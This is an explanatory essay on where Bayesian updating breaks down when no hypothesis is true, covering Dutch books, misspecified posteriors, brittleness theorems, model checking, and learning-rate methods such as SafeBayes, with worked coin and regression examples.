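# Where Bayesian reasoning fails in open-ended AI systems, and what has been proposed instead

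## What Bayesian reasoning is and what it assumes

Bayesian reasoning is a method of learning from evidence. A reasoner lists possible descriptions of the world, gives each a probability, and revises those probabilities by a fixed rule as data come in. The method is named after Thomas Bayes, whose essay on the subject appeared in 1763. It now underlies much of statistics and the philosophy of science, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) often describe an ideal learner as one that reasons this way. That ideal depends on conditions that can hold in a problem about coins but usually don't hold for an AI system that takes questions from anyone or carries out tasks across the internet.

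### The method in one example

Suppose that a coin is either fair, with a 0.5 chance of heads, or loaded, with a 0.8 chance. These two descriptions make up the hypothesis class, the set of descriptions to which the reasoner gives any probability at all. Before the first toss the reasoner thinks them equally likely, so each has a prior probability of 0.5. The coin then lands heads three times running. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it gives to the data actually observed: 0.5³ = 0.125 for the fair coin and 0.8³ = 0.512 for the loaded one. Bayes' rule turns priors and likelihoods into posterior probabilities, those that hold once the data are in:

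P(hypothesis | data) = P(data | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) / P(data)

The denominator is the sum of likelihood times prior over the whole class, here 0.0625 + 0.256 = 0.3185, so the posterior is about 0.20 for the fair coin and 0.80 for the loaded one. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, the rule for a finite list of hypotheses requires that they exclude one another and that the reasoner be certain one of them is true. Dividing by the sum builds in that certainty, because the posterior adds up to 1 however badly every hypothesis fits, and the one that fits least badly gets most of the probability.

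To predict the next toss, the reasoner averages the probability of heads under each hypothesis, weighted by that hypothesis's posterior probability. The result is about 0.74, up from 0.65 before the first toss.

The agent uses a similar average to choose between actions. A utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for the agent, and the expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. For example, if utility is money, a ticket that costs 7 dollars and pays 10 on heads is worth 6.50 before the first toss, so the agent doesn't buy it. After three heads the ticket is worth 7.41, so the agent would buy it at the same price.

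### The case for it

The best-known defence of the probability axioms is a betting argument that goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti in the 1920s and 1930s. If an agent gives a statement a probability of 0.75 and its negation 0.30, then by these probabilities it should be willing to pay 75 dollars for a ticket worth 100 if the statement is true, and 30 dollars for a ticket worth 100 if it is false. Exactly one ticket will pay, so the agent spends 105 dollars to collect 100. A set of bets that are each acceptable by the agent's own probabilities but together certain to lose is called a Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the general theorem that whenever an agent's betting prices break the axioms of probability, someone can construct a Dutch book against it. It also gives the converse, which John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved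 independently in 1955, that prices that obey the axioms are safe from Dutch books, at least those with a finite number of bets.

David Lewis extended the argument to updating. Let an agent give some evidence E a probability of 0.5, and give a statement A a probability of 0.8 on the supposition that E is true. Bayes' rule would take the agent to 0.8 on learning E, but this agent plans to move to 0.6. A bookmaker sells it three tickets at prices it finds fair:

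- 40 dollars for a ticket that pays 100 if A and E are both true
- 40 dollars for a ticket that pays 80 if E is false
- 10 dollars for a ticket that pays 20 if E is true

The agent has paid 90 dollars. If E turns out false, it collects 80. If E is true, it collects 20 and sells the ticket on A back for 60, which is now its fair price. Either way, it gets back 80 dollars and loses 10.

Philosophers have found several gaps in the betting argument for updating by Bayes' rule. An agent can decline to bet. Bas van Fraassen pointed out that the bookmaker must know beforehand how the agent plans to depart from the rule, so the argument counts against adopting such a plan, not against every change of mind. Dmitri Gallow's objection, which matters more for open-ended settings, is that the possible pieces of evidence must form a partition, a list from which the agent will learn exactly one item. If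 they overlap, a bookmaker can make a Dutch book even against an agent who follows Bayes' rule. The argument therefore requires a complete list of what the agent might learn. Coherence also has little to do with accuracy, since someone who is certain that a fair coin is loaded can be coherent.

Abraham Wald's defence of Bayesian reasoning compares decision rules by their risk, which is the expected loss if a given description of the world is true. One rule dominates another if its risk is no higher under any possible truth and lower under at least one, and a rule is admissible if no other rule dominates it. In *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, Wald (1947) showed that, under weak conditions, for any decision rule there is a rule that is Bayesian under some prior and whose risk is at least as low whatever the truth. Statisticians call results of this kind complete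 class theorems.

*Bayes with No Shame* (Polson and Zantedeschi, 2026) explains geometrically, for a finite number of possible truths, why an admissible rule minimises expected loss under some prior. Each rule is a point whose coordinates are its risks under each truth. A decision maker can choose between two rules at random, so every point on the line between two attainable points is also attainable, and the set is convex. An admissible rule sits on the set's lower edge, where a flat plane can touch the set without cutting into it. The plane's tilt gives a non-negative weight for each truth. Scaled to add up to 1, these weights are that prior.

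Their coin example shows how a sensible-looking rule can fail the test. The rule forecasts the next toss from the raw frequency of heads so far, so after three heads in three tosses it gives tails a probability of zero. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so if the next toss were a tail, the loss would be infinite. Any coin that can land both ways will sometimes start with an all-heads run of any given length, so the rule's risk is infinite at every sample size. The Bayesian forecast for heads, (heads + ½) / (tosses + 1), gives tails a probability of one in eight after the same three tosses, and its risk stays finite.

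Complete class theorems need regularity conditions. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016) notes that Bayesian rules generally do not form a complete class when the set of possible truths is not compact (roughly, when it is unbounded or lacks its end points). Admissibility is also a weak requirement. A forecaster who says 0.8 before every toss, regardless of earlier results, is admissible, because no other rule does as well if the chance really is 0.8. Admissibility also compares rules only across the truths that the analyst has listed.

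Another objection is that priors are personal. The standard reply is a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962. Suppose two reasoners watch the same data, and the second gives positive probability to every event to which the first does, a condition called absolute continuity. Then the first reasoner assigns probability 1 to their probabilities for all future events converging. QuantEcon's lecture *Merging of Opinions* simulates a sceptic who initially gives heads a probability of 0.11 and an optimist who gives it 0.89, as they watch a coin whose chance of heads is 0.65. After 600 tosses, their forecasts of the next toss differ by only about 0.01. Their opinions about the whole future converge more slowly, with the largest gap between their probabilities for any future event falling from 0.99 to 0.23 over the same tosses.

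The theorem becomes one about learning if the true process takes the first reasoner's place. The forecasts of a reasoner who has ruled out nothing that can really happen will then converge to those of the true process. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that this condition is essentially necessary. QuantEcon shows that when each reasoner is certain of something the other rules out, the gap can stay at its maximum of 1 for ever. The condition is also easier to break than it looks. Both priors in the simulation give zero probability to a long-run frequency of exactly 0.65, so the theorem does not apply to that coin, and the agreement there comes from a different result about large samples. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) gives a Bayesian reading of the theorem, in which it establishes only that the first forecaster *believes* the two sets of forecasts will converge,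 not that they actually will.

### A bound that holds for any data

Another guarantee, about total log loss, holds even when every hypothesis is false. Total log loss over a sequence of forecasts is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave in advance to the whole sequence of outcomes. With the natural logarithm, it is measured in nats, and a forecast of 0.5 for a coin flip adds 0.69 nats whether the coin lands heads or tails.

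Write w for the prior weight of some hypothesis in the class and p(x) for the probability it gives to the observed sequence x. The Bayesian forecaster predicts with a mixture, the weighted sum of all the hypotheses' probabilities. No term of that sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any single term:

mixture(x) ≥ w × p(x)

Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

total loss of mixture ≤ total loss of hypothesis + ln(1/w)

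*Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) gives this short derivation in full. After three heads in the coin example, the mixture has lost 1.14 nats and the loaded hypothesis has lost 0.67. The difference of 0.47 is within the limit of ln 2, or about 0.69. With 1,000 equally weighted hypotheses, the limit is ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, even after a billion forecasts.

The derivation does not require any hypothesis to be true. Suppose the coin alternates between heads and tails for 1,000 tosses, so that both hypotheses are false. The fair-coin hypothesis loses 693.1 nats and the mixture loses 693.8, so the bound holds, with the excess almost equal to the ln 2 it allows. But the mixture still gives heads a probability of about one half before every toss, while a person who spotted the pattern after a dozen tosses would lose almost nothing from then on. The bound guarantees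 only that the mixture does nearly as well as the best hypothesis in the class, however poor that hypothesis is.

If one of the hypotheses is true, the same inequality implies that the mixture's forecasts approach the true probabilities. At each step, the expected extra log loss from predicting with the mixture instead of the true distribution is a KL divergence, which is never negative. Since the sum of these divergences over all steps cannot exceed ln(1/w), they must shrink to zero. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025) base their analysis of one-step-ahead merging on this sum in *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures*. Hutter, in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, proves several similar results, all for a true distribution known to belong to the class. If no hypothesis is true, the differences in loss at each step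 can be positive or negative, so the argument fails, and in some cases the posterior never settles on the best hypothesis available.

The constant limit also requires the hypothesis to have a prior weight w above zero. If the coin's chance of heads may be any number between 0 and 1, a smooth prior gives each single value a weight of zero, so ln(1/w) is infinite. Polson and Zantedeschi give a weaker bound for the forecast (heads + ½) / (tosses + 1). The forecast's average excess per toss over the best constant forecast shrinks like (ln n)/n after n tosses, so the total excess grows like ln n.

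If a forecaster adds a hypothesis to its list and gives it half the prior weight, its total loss on any sequence rises by at most ln 2, which adds nothing to the long-run average. On data from the process that hypothesis describes, its average excess loss, compared with forecasting from the process's true probabilities, falls to zero. *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (2020) uses this to show that when no forecaster can bring the long-run excess to zero on every process in a set, no forecaster for that set is admissible, because mixing in one more process always improves on it.

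### What the method takes for granted

Behind these results stand five assumptions.

- A true hypothesis is in the class and has a prior probability above zero. Learning theorists call this realizability, or a grain of truth, and its failure is misspecification. The alternating coin was a case of it.
- The prior expresses what the reasoner really believes. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, observes that a prior over a continuous quantity makes infinitely many probability statements, and that nobody can elicit them all in the time a real problem allows. Bayesians also disagree about which priors are permissible: subjective Bayesians accept any coherent one, while objective Bayesians want probability spread evenly unless there is a reason to do otherwise.
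- The list of possibilities is fixed. Bayes' rule moves probability among hypotheses already on the list and has no step for adding one.
- Computation costs nothing. The denominator in Bayes' rule is a sum over the entire class, and *On Experiments* (2025) concedes that admissible rules may be hard to implement. The axioms also require certainty about every logical truth, including those that nobody has yet proved.
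- The reasoner stands outside the world it models. Nothing the reasoner thinks about the coin affects how it lands. An AI system, by contrast, runs on hardware inside its environment, its answers change what people do and ask next, and a complete hypothesis about that environment would have to describe the system itself.

Bayesian reasoning requires the prior to match the user's beliefs and the likelihood to match how the data arose. Jewson writes that these requirements are "almost never satisfied in practice", and few Bayesians would disagree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they usually reply that theorists can remove idealisations one at a time, as scientists do; that an ideal can be worth approaching even if no one reaches it; and that the simplifications are part of what makes Bayesian statistics usable. These replies are reasonable when the departures from these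 requirements are small, or when someone can check how much they distort the answer.

An AI system's situation is open-ended to the extent that the five assumptions fail. Statisticians have an older and narrower term, "M-open", which José Bernardo and Adrian Smith used in a 1994 textbook for problems where the analyst keeps using Bayes' rule while knowing that no model in the class (the M) is true. Only realizability, the assumption that the class contains the true model, has to fail in an M-open problem. The problem can still have a fixed list of hypotheses, a prior that reflects the analyst's beliefs, ample computing power and an observer outside the system. Collecting more data also helps least with the failure of realizability. In models with a finite number of parameters, as Jewson notes, the influence of the prior fades as data accumulate, but more data generally do nothing to correct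 a wrong model.

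## Learning when every hypothesis is false

Bayes' rule still produces a posterior when every hypothesis in the class is false. As data accumulate, the posterior usually concentrates on the hypothesis closest to the truth in KL divergence, which is the one with the lowest expected log loss. The harm from relying on this false hypothesis depends on what the forecasts are used for.

### Where the posterior ends up

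If the coin in the earlier example really lands heads 70% of the time, both hypotheses are false, since one gives heads a chance of 0.5 and the other 0.8. Compared with forecasting from the true chance, the fair hypothesis adds an average of 0.082 nats of log loss per toss, and the loaded hypothesis adds 0.028. The difference of 0.054 nats accumulates over the tosses, and the posterior odds for the loaded coin grow exponentially with the total. After 100 tosses with 70 heads, a reasoner who began with equal priors favours the loaded coin by about 224 to 1. The reasoner then values a ticket that pays 10 dollars on heads at almost 8 dollars, although it is worth 7, and as the tosses continue the valuation gets closer to 8.

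In 1966, Robert Berk published the classic theorem on how the posterior behaves when every hypothesis is false, and Bas Kleijn and Aad van der Vaart later extended it. According to Jewson, they showed that under regularity conditions the posterior settles on the member of the class closest in KL divergence to the true distribution, and that in models with finitely many parameters it forms a bell curve around that member.

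For some purposes, the closest hypothesis is fully adequate. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, show this for linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of inputs plus Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise. The KL-closest hypothesis there has the smallest expected squared error in the class. Its noise variance equals its own average squared error, so it correctly estimates how far off its predictions will be on average.

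The closest Gaussian to a distribution is useless for other purposes, such as estimating the probability of extreme values. It has the same mean and standard deviation as the distribution, but its tails can be very different. Under a Gaussian, a value six or more standard deviations from the mean has a probability of about two in a billion. Under other distributions with the same mean and standard deviation, the probability can be as high as one in 36, about 14 million times as much. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2015) make this comparison in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*. They admit that it is extreme and that data from such a distribution would soon look odd. They worry more about a distribution that looks Gaussian in the middle but has somewhat fatter tails, because a reasonable amount of data may not reveal the difference and disasters occur in the tails.

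Outliers can also greatly change which hypothesis is closest. Log loss grows without limit as the probability a hypothesis gave to what happened approaches zero, so a few extreme values can outweigh all the other data. If 99% of a sensor's readings scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and a fault turns the other 1% into readings of 100, the closest Gaussian has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 10, which describes neither the good readings nor the faulty ones.

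When two false hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the posterior can strongly favor one of them instead of staying near one half each. Grünwald and van Ommen give the example of a fair coin and two hypotheses, one that the chance of heads is 0.2 and the other that it is 0.8. Every head multiplies the odds for 0.8 by four, and every tail divides them by four. After 100 tosses with 55 heads and 45 tails, the odds are about a million to one. A fair coin produces an imbalance at least that large, in either direction, in more than a third of 100-toss sequences. With more tosses, the odds will eventually favor the other hypothesis, and the reasoner will become just as sure of that one. The biologist Ziheng Yang has conjectured that this effect explains why Bayesian reconstructions of evolutionary trees are often far too confident.

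### Two sequences that no biased coin produces

A larger class of hypotheses doesn't necessarily help. If the class contains every possible chance of heads between 0 and 1, with a uniform prior, the predicted chance of heads on the next toss is (heads + 1) / (tosses + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. But every hypothesis in the class still treats the tosses as independent, so all of them are false if one toss affects the next.

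If the coin strictly alternates, the reasoner again misses the pattern, and its forecast converges to 1/2. This matches the actual frequency of heads, so the misspecification is harmless for estimating the number of heads in the next thousand tosses. The estimate will be correct, though its margin of error will be wider than necessary.

Now let the coin land heads once, then tails twice, then heads four times, then tails eight times, with each run twice as long as the one before. Laplace's rule gives these forecasts at the end of each run:

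| Run just finished | Tosses so far | Probability that the next toss is the same | What comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 head | 1 | 0.67 | 2 tails |
| 2 tails | 3 | 0.60 | 4 heads |
| 4 heads | 7 | 0.67 | 8 tails |
| 8 tails | 15 | 0.65 | 16 heads |
| 16 heads | 31 | 0.67 | 32 tails |

At the end of every run, the reasoner gives a probability of about 2/3 to the outcome that will not appear in the next run. The forecast takes about a third of that next run to return to even odds, and the runs keep growing. In the twentieth run, it favours the wrong outcome for about 175,000 consecutive tosses. Convergence theorems don't help here, because the frequency of heads never settles and so no single bias remains the best fit. The posterior still narrows, and its standard deviation is below 0.0005 after a million tosses, but its centre keeps moving between 1/3 and 2/3.

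Total log loss doesn't reveal the problem. At the end of a long run, it averages about 0.64 nats per toss, slightly better than the 0.69 of a forecaster who always gives even odds. The guarantee about total log loss holds throughout, but it doesn't protect someone who must place a large bet at the end of a run.

### Intervals that are too narrow

Even when the posterior is centred in the right place, its width can be wrong. Suppose an analyst estimates a mean from n independent measurements and assumes their variance is 1, when it is actually 4. With a flat prior, the 95% posterior interval is the sample average plus or minus 1.96/√n. The sample average has a true standard deviation of 2/√n, so the interval extends only 0.98 standard deviations to each side. Its coverage, the share of repeated cases in which it contains the true mean, is about 67%. With a hundred times as much data, the interval's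 width and the estimate's typical error both shrink by a factor of ten, so the coverage stays at 67%.

The analyst in this example could estimate the variance, but that wouldn't help if the model were wrong in some other way. Suppose the variance really is 1, but each measurement appears in the dataset four times and the model treats the copies as independent. The interval is then half as wide as it should be, and again it covers the true mean 67% of the time. According to Jewson, intervals fail in this way because the model determines the width of the posterior, while the actual process determines how much the estimate varies from sample to sample, and the two agree in general only when the model is correct.

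### A good model that the posterior misses

In the examples so far, no hypothesis in the class predicted much better than the ones the posterior favored. Grünwald and van Ommen built a regression problem in which the class contains an excellent predictor, but the posterior takes a long time to concentrate on it.

A fair coin toss determines how each data point is generated. On heads, the input is a random number between −1 and 1, and the output is Gaussian noise around 0. On tails, the input and output are both exactly 0. The candidate models are polynomial curves of degree 0 to 50, nested so that each model includes the simpler ones. They all assume noise of the same size at every input, which is false because the points at the origin have no noise. The class still contains the true average output at every input, which is the flat line at zero. This line is the best hypothesis in the class,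 and it belongs to the simplest model, to which the prior gives substantial weight.

After 100 points, the average curve under the posterior is well away from zero on both sides of the origin. If the reasoner learns only from the noisy points, roughly half of the data, its predictions are very good, so the error comes from adding the other 50 or so points, which all lie exactly on the correct line.

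The main runs replace powers of one number with up to 50 independent Gaussian inputs, of which only the first four affect the output. The nested models now differ in how many inputs they use, and half the points are again at the origin. Averaged over 30 runs, the posterior shifts to models with far more inputs than the four needed. Until about the hundredth data point, its squared error is about three times that of the best hypothesis, and it also understates its own error. The posterior eventually recovers, but this takes much more data when the models may use up to 100 inputs, and the trend suggests that it would never recover with an unlimited number. Grünwald and van Ommen don't prove this for regression, but Grünwald and John Langford had earlier proved that permanent failure can occur in a more artificial classification problem.

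Several controls suggest that the false noise assumption is the cause. When the data fit the model, standard Bayesian inference does very well, and raising the limit from 50 inputs to 100 makes no visible difference. The effect is smaller but still present when the easy points lie near the origin instead of exactly on it. Other priors mostly don't help, though one common prior works well until the share of easy points is increased. The failure is not limited to Bayesian methods, since cross-validation and two standard criteria for choosing between models, AIC and BIC, also have severe problems on these data. Grünwald and van Ommen call their set-up "evilly chosen" and leave open how often real data behave like this.

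### Why good log loss can go with bad predictions

The result is compatible with the bound on total log loss, which holds for any data, because the Bayesian forecast is a mixture of hypotheses. In regression, a single hypothesis with nearly the best log loss must also have nearly the best squared error, but a mixture need not. A mixture's forecasts can differ from those of every hypothesis in it. In the class with chances of 0.2 and 0.8, for example, an equal mixture gives the correct probability for a fair coin, while each hypothesis alone loses an extra 0.22 nats per toss.

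In the regression problem, the mixture of complicated curves gives a very narrow forecast at the origin, where all those points lie. It therefore assigns each of them a very high probability density and has a much lower log loss on them than the flat line does. Away from the origin the centre of the forecast is off, which raises the log loss, but by less than the points at the origin lower it. The mixture's total log loss is lower than that of the best single hypothesis in the class. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression, because log loss also measures how far a code can compress the data. Squared error depends only on the centre of the forecast, so the narrow forecast at the origin does not offset the errors elsewhere.

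Whether this is a failure therefore depends on the goal. The standard posterior is still the right choice for compressing data or minimizing log loss, but it is unreliable for estimating the regression curve. The problem would also disappear if the class contained every mixture of its members, but in regression that means allowing noise distributions that mix arbitrarily many Gaussians, which isn't practical.

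Hypercompression can be detected. If the prior and the model were right, the mixture would beat a hypothesis drawn from the prior by K nats or more with probability at most e^(−K). In one run, the mixture's lead around the ninetieth data point was large enough to put this bound below e^(−30), or about one in ten trillion.

### Brittleness

Practitioners often hope that a nearly right model will give nearly right answers, which is reasonable for problems with a finite number of outcomes. Owhadi and colleagues give the example of a bag of 102 coins, one of which always lands heads while the rest are fair. If someone draws a coin and gets ten heads in ten tosses, the probability that it is the one that always lands heads is about 0.91. An analyst who wrongly assumed that the bag held 100 coins, and who treated slightly unbalanced coins as fair, would get almost the same number.

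Their theorems concern continuous outcomes, and a small example shows the mechanism. An unknown distribution produces numbers between 0 and 1, and we want to estimate its mean from a single observation, 0.5, recorded to finite precision. Model A has one parameter, θ, with a uniform prior between 0 and 1. It puts most of the probability near 0 when θ is near 0, and near 1 when θ is near 1. The posterior estimate of the mean is 0.5, as expected.

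Model B is the same except in a narrow gap around 0.5, where the probability density is a billion times lower than in model A for every θ below 0.999. A narrow enough gap makes the two models as close as one likes in total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. But the observation falls in the gap, where hypotheses with θ above 0.999 also make a value unlikely, though far less unlikely than the other hypotheses now do. Their prior probability was one in a thousand, but after the observation they are favoured by more than a thousand to one. The estimate of the mean jumps from 0.5 to almost 1. A mirror-image model would move it to almost 0.

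The general theorem covers most models with parameters, any quantity of interest and any number of observations. However small the permitted change to the model, it can move the posterior estimate to either end of the range that the original prior allowed if the observations are precise enough. *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2018) gives a companion result for partly specified priors. Even if an analyst fixes the prior distribution of the unknown distribution's mean, mean square and any finite number of further moments, the priors that fit this specification give posterior estimates of the mean anywhere from 0 to 1 when the data are precise enough.

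An obvious objection is that nobody would choose model B, because its gap sits exactly where the observation fell, so its inventor must have seen the data first. Owhadi and colleagues answer that sensitivity analysis always involves finding the worst prior given the data, so ruling out such priors means giving up that kind of analysis. They also consider banning hypotheses that make the data extremely improbable. In one example, the highest estimate of some probability under any permitted prior is 0.5 before the data. If the hypotheses can give the data a probability up to a factor of 2 above or below a reference value, the highest posterior estimate is 0.8, and with a factor of 10 it is 0.99. With a factor of 1 it stays at 0.5, but then every hypothesis gives the data the same probability and nobody learns anything. They conclude that there is a trade-off between robustness and the capacity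 to learn.

Sprungk (2020), in *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems*, proves that posteriors are stable if one instead measures a change to the model by how much it alters the log-likelihood of the observed data, averaged over the prior. When a change is small by this measure, the posterior moves by at most a constant times the size of the change. Model B is not close to model A by this measure, because the gap lowers the log-likelihood by almost 21 nats for nearly every θ.

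Sprungk gives a similar bound for changes to the prior, with constant 2/Z. Here Z is the average likelihood under the prior, on a scale where no likelihood exceeds 1. When Z is 0.01, a change of 0.001 in the prior moves the posterior by at most 0.2 in total variation. When Z is 0.0001, the bound for the same change is 20, which is uninformative because total variation cannot exceed 1. Z generally falls as data accumulate, so the guarantee weakens as the posterior becomes more concentrated. This reflects real sensitivity to the prior as well as any looseness in the bound. A tiny change to a continuous prior can remove a small region around the true value, and with enough data the total variation between the two posteriors then approaches 1.

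Neither side has shown that ordinary priors give wildly wrong answers on ordinary data. The brittleness theorems are about worst cases, which occur only when someone deliberately matches the model's flaw to the observed data, or when the two match through very bad luck. The theorems do undermine the common reassurance that a model is "approximately right", because this guarantees little about the posterior unless "approximately" is defined.

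### Checking the model and replacing it

Few practising Bayesians would have trusted these models for long. Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi defend a view of Bayesian statistics in which the posterior shows what follows from a set of assumptions, which the analyst then tests and changes if they fail. Bruinsma, Foong and Turner endorse this view in *What Keeps a Bayesian Awake At Night?* and say many people already work this way.

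A common tool is the posterior predictive check, in which the analyst simulates new datasets from the fitted model and compares them with the real one. After 63 tosses of the coin with doubling runs, 21 of them heads, simulated sequences typically have a longest run of about eight tails, while the real sequence has a run of 32. The analyst might then add hypotheses under which each toss tends to repeat the last. A forecaster who always expects a repeat is wrong only when a new run starts, which happens 19 times in the first million tosses. A plot of the regression data would show half the points at the origin, and Grünwald and van Ommen agree that an analyst who saw it would probably choose a better model. Even model B fails a check, because after the update it produces values as low as 0.5 only about once in a thousand draws.

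This is a good answer to most of the examples above, but it relies on a person working outside the Bayesian calculation. Owhadi and colleagues similarly observe that some successes of Bayesian inference, on close inspection, involve a non-Bayesian feedback loop. An AI system running unattended would have to supply that loop itself.

A program could detect some cases in which all its hypotheses are false. Grünwald and van Ommen describe a quantity it can track: the average log loss of hypotheses drawn from the posterior, minus the log loss of the mixture. They prove, for a simplified setting, that the expected running total grows very slowly if the model is right, so a large total is a warning. This check would flag both the regression problem and the two equally wrong coins. It would miss the coin that lands heads 70% of the time, because there the posterior settles on 0.8 and the difference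 shrinks to zero. Counting heads would catch that error but miss the alternating coin. Every check misses some faults, so someone has to decide which faults matter.

Someone also has to decide how much error to tolerate, because when every model is false, a system that discards each one it can reject will not keep any for long. For example, if a coin's true chance of heads is 0.5001, a billion tosses are enough to reject the hypothesis that it is fair, even though that hypothesis is good enough for almost any purpose.

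Finding a replacement model is the harder step. If the designers wrote a list of fallback models in advance, the system has a larger hypothesis class, and the same questions apply to it. If the system invents new models after seeing the data, it needs some procedure other than Bayes' rule. The data used to devise a new model then also appear to confirm it, a problem Bruinsma and colleagues call double-dipping. A system that revises its model until the checks pass may end up with one that fits only past data. New data would expose this, but the system may have to act before they arrive, and its actions may keep it from ever seeing the data that would count against its model.

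A more modest response, which a program can carry out without any new hypotheses, is to keep the wrong model and let the data move the posterior less. SafeBayes, Grünwald and van Ommen's own repair, does this when it detects a problem.

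## Changing how the posterior weighs the data

SafeBayes departs from Bayes' rule, so it needs its own justification. Statisticians have found one by describing the ordinary posterior as the solution to an optimisation problem. This description doesn't assume that any hypothesis is true, and it shows which parts of the rule one could change.

### The posterior as a compromise

Suppose a reasoner may spread its belief over the hypotheses in any way. Write q for the distribution it chooses, and give each choice a cost:

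cost of q = average log loss of the hypotheses on the data, weighted by q + KL divergence of q from the prior

The log loss is lower for hypotheses that fit the data better, and the KL divergence grows as beliefs move away from the prior. In the first coin example, after three heads, keeping the prior gives a sum of 1.37 nats, all of it log loss. Putting all belief on the loaded coin gives 1.36 nats, of which 0.69 is KL divergence. The ordinary posterior, with 0.80 on the loaded coin, gives 1.14 nats, the lowest of any distribution. This is because the sum for any distribution q equals the mixture's log loss on the data, which doesn't depend on q, plus the KL divergence of q from the posterior. That divergence is zero only when q is the posterior.

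Arnold Zellner made a similar argument in 1988, that Bayes' rule is the only rule that conserves information. Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif (2026), in *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules*, object that this conclusion depends on how Zellner measured information. By his measure, every other rule loses information, even one whose posterior is more concentrated around the true value.

Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, use the optimisation problem to justify updating when no hypothesis is true. The reasoner looks for the hypothesis with the lowest expected loss on data from the real process, and such a hypothesis can exist even if every hypothesis is false. A prior of 0.5 on the loaded coin means an even chance that it is the best hypothesis available, so the reasoner can hold this prior while knowing that the coin is neither fair nor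 loaded. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker choose KL divergence as the penalty because they require that updating on one batch of data and then another give the same result as updating on both at once.

This defends the use of the posterior but doesn't make it more accurate. For log loss, the solution is still the ordinary posterior, with the same faults. But a reasoner can change both the loss and its weight in the objective.

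### A learning rate on the likelihood

Multiplying the log loss by a number w, the learning rate, changes the solution to

generalised posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^w

where ∝ means that the right-hand side still has to be scaled to add up to 1. A rate of 1 gives standard Bayes, and a rate of 0 leaves the prior unchanged. When the hypotheses treat the data as independent, a rate of 1/2 makes a hundred observations count like fifty. For the two equally wrong coins, 55 heads and 45 tails gave odds of about a million to one. A rate of 1/2 reduces them to about a thousand to one, and a rate of 1/10 to four to one.

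The analyst in the earlier example assumed a variance of 1 when it was really 4, so the 95% interval had only 67% coverage. A learning rate of 1/4 multiplies the posterior variance by four, from 1/n to 4/n. The interval becomes the sample average plus or minus 3.92/√n, or 1.96 times the average's true standard deviation, so its coverage is 95%. The same rate also corrects the posterior for the dataset in which every measurement appeared four times.

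Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, give the ideal learning rate for estimating a mean as the assumed variance divided by the true variance. An analyst who knew that ratio could correct the model instead. Raising a Gaussian likelihood with variance 1 to the power 1/4, for example, gives the same posterior as assuming a variance of 4. A learning rate is therefore most useful when the analyst can choose it without knowing exactly what is wrong with the model.

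### How SafeBayes chooses the rate

SafeBayes tests each candidate rate on the data in order:

1. List the candidate rates. Grünwald and van Ommen mostly used 25 values between 1 and 1/256, each about a fifth smaller than the one before.
2. For one of these rates, compute the generalised posterior from all the data before the next point, beginning with the prior.
3. Find the log loss of each hypothesis on the next point, and average these losses under that posterior.
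4. Move on one point and repeat, adding up the averages until the data run out.
5. Do the same for every other rate, and choose the one with the lowest total.

A more conventional Bayesian approach would score the mixture's forecast of each point instead of averaging the losses of individual hypotheses. On the regression data from the previous section, it picks a rate close to 1 and so changes little. Scoring the curves individually removes the advantage the mixture gains by combining bad ones. A lower rate then helps because it favors simpler curves. When the set of inputs is fixed, halving the rate has the same effect on the fitted curve as doubling the penalty on large coefficients.

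For the polynomial version of the problem with 100 data points, SafeBayes set the learning rate to about 0.4 and predicted very well. In the main runs, which allowed up to 50 inputs, it quickly found the right number. It needed about twice as much data as with a correct model, which is reasonable because half the points carried little information. Raising the limit to 100 inputs made almost no difference.

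When the model was correct, SafeBayes did slightly worse than standard Bayes, except in one experiment where the model always used all 50 inputs. SafeBayes did better there because the true coefficients were much smaller than the prior suggested. Grünwald and van Ommen tested four versions of SafeBayes, and one was sometimes worse than standard Bayes even when the model was misspecified.

Grünwald had earlier proved that the posteriors SafeBayes produces, averaged over all sample sizes so far, concentrate on the best hypothesis. The proof assumes that the prior puts enough weight near that hypothesis, and that there is a fixed limit on the ratio between the probabilities any two hypotheses give the same outcome. Gaussian noise violates the second assumption, so the evidence that SafeBayes works for regression is experimental. The method also takes a lot of computation, since testing 25 learning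 rates on 100 data points requires 2,500 posteriors.

### Four methods, four answers

Wu and Martin compared SafeBayes with three other ways of choosing the rate. In their hardest regression test, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.01, 0.1 or 1 depending on one of the inputs, while the model assumed a single noise level. The table gives averages over 1,000 simulated datasets. Coverage is how often each method's region contained the true coefficients, with a target of 95%.

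| Method | How it sets the rate | Rate, 100 points | Coverage, 100 points | Coverage, 400 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syring and Martin | Makes regions from resampled data cover the original estimate 95% of the time | 0.54 | 98% | 95% |
| SafeBayes | Minimises the average log loss of individual hypotheses | 0.75 | 87% | 84% |
| Holmes and Walker | Matches the information gain expected if the model were true | 0.94 | 80% | 81% |
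| Lyddon and colleagues | Matches the spread of estimates from randomly reweighted data | 2.45 | 38% | 69% |

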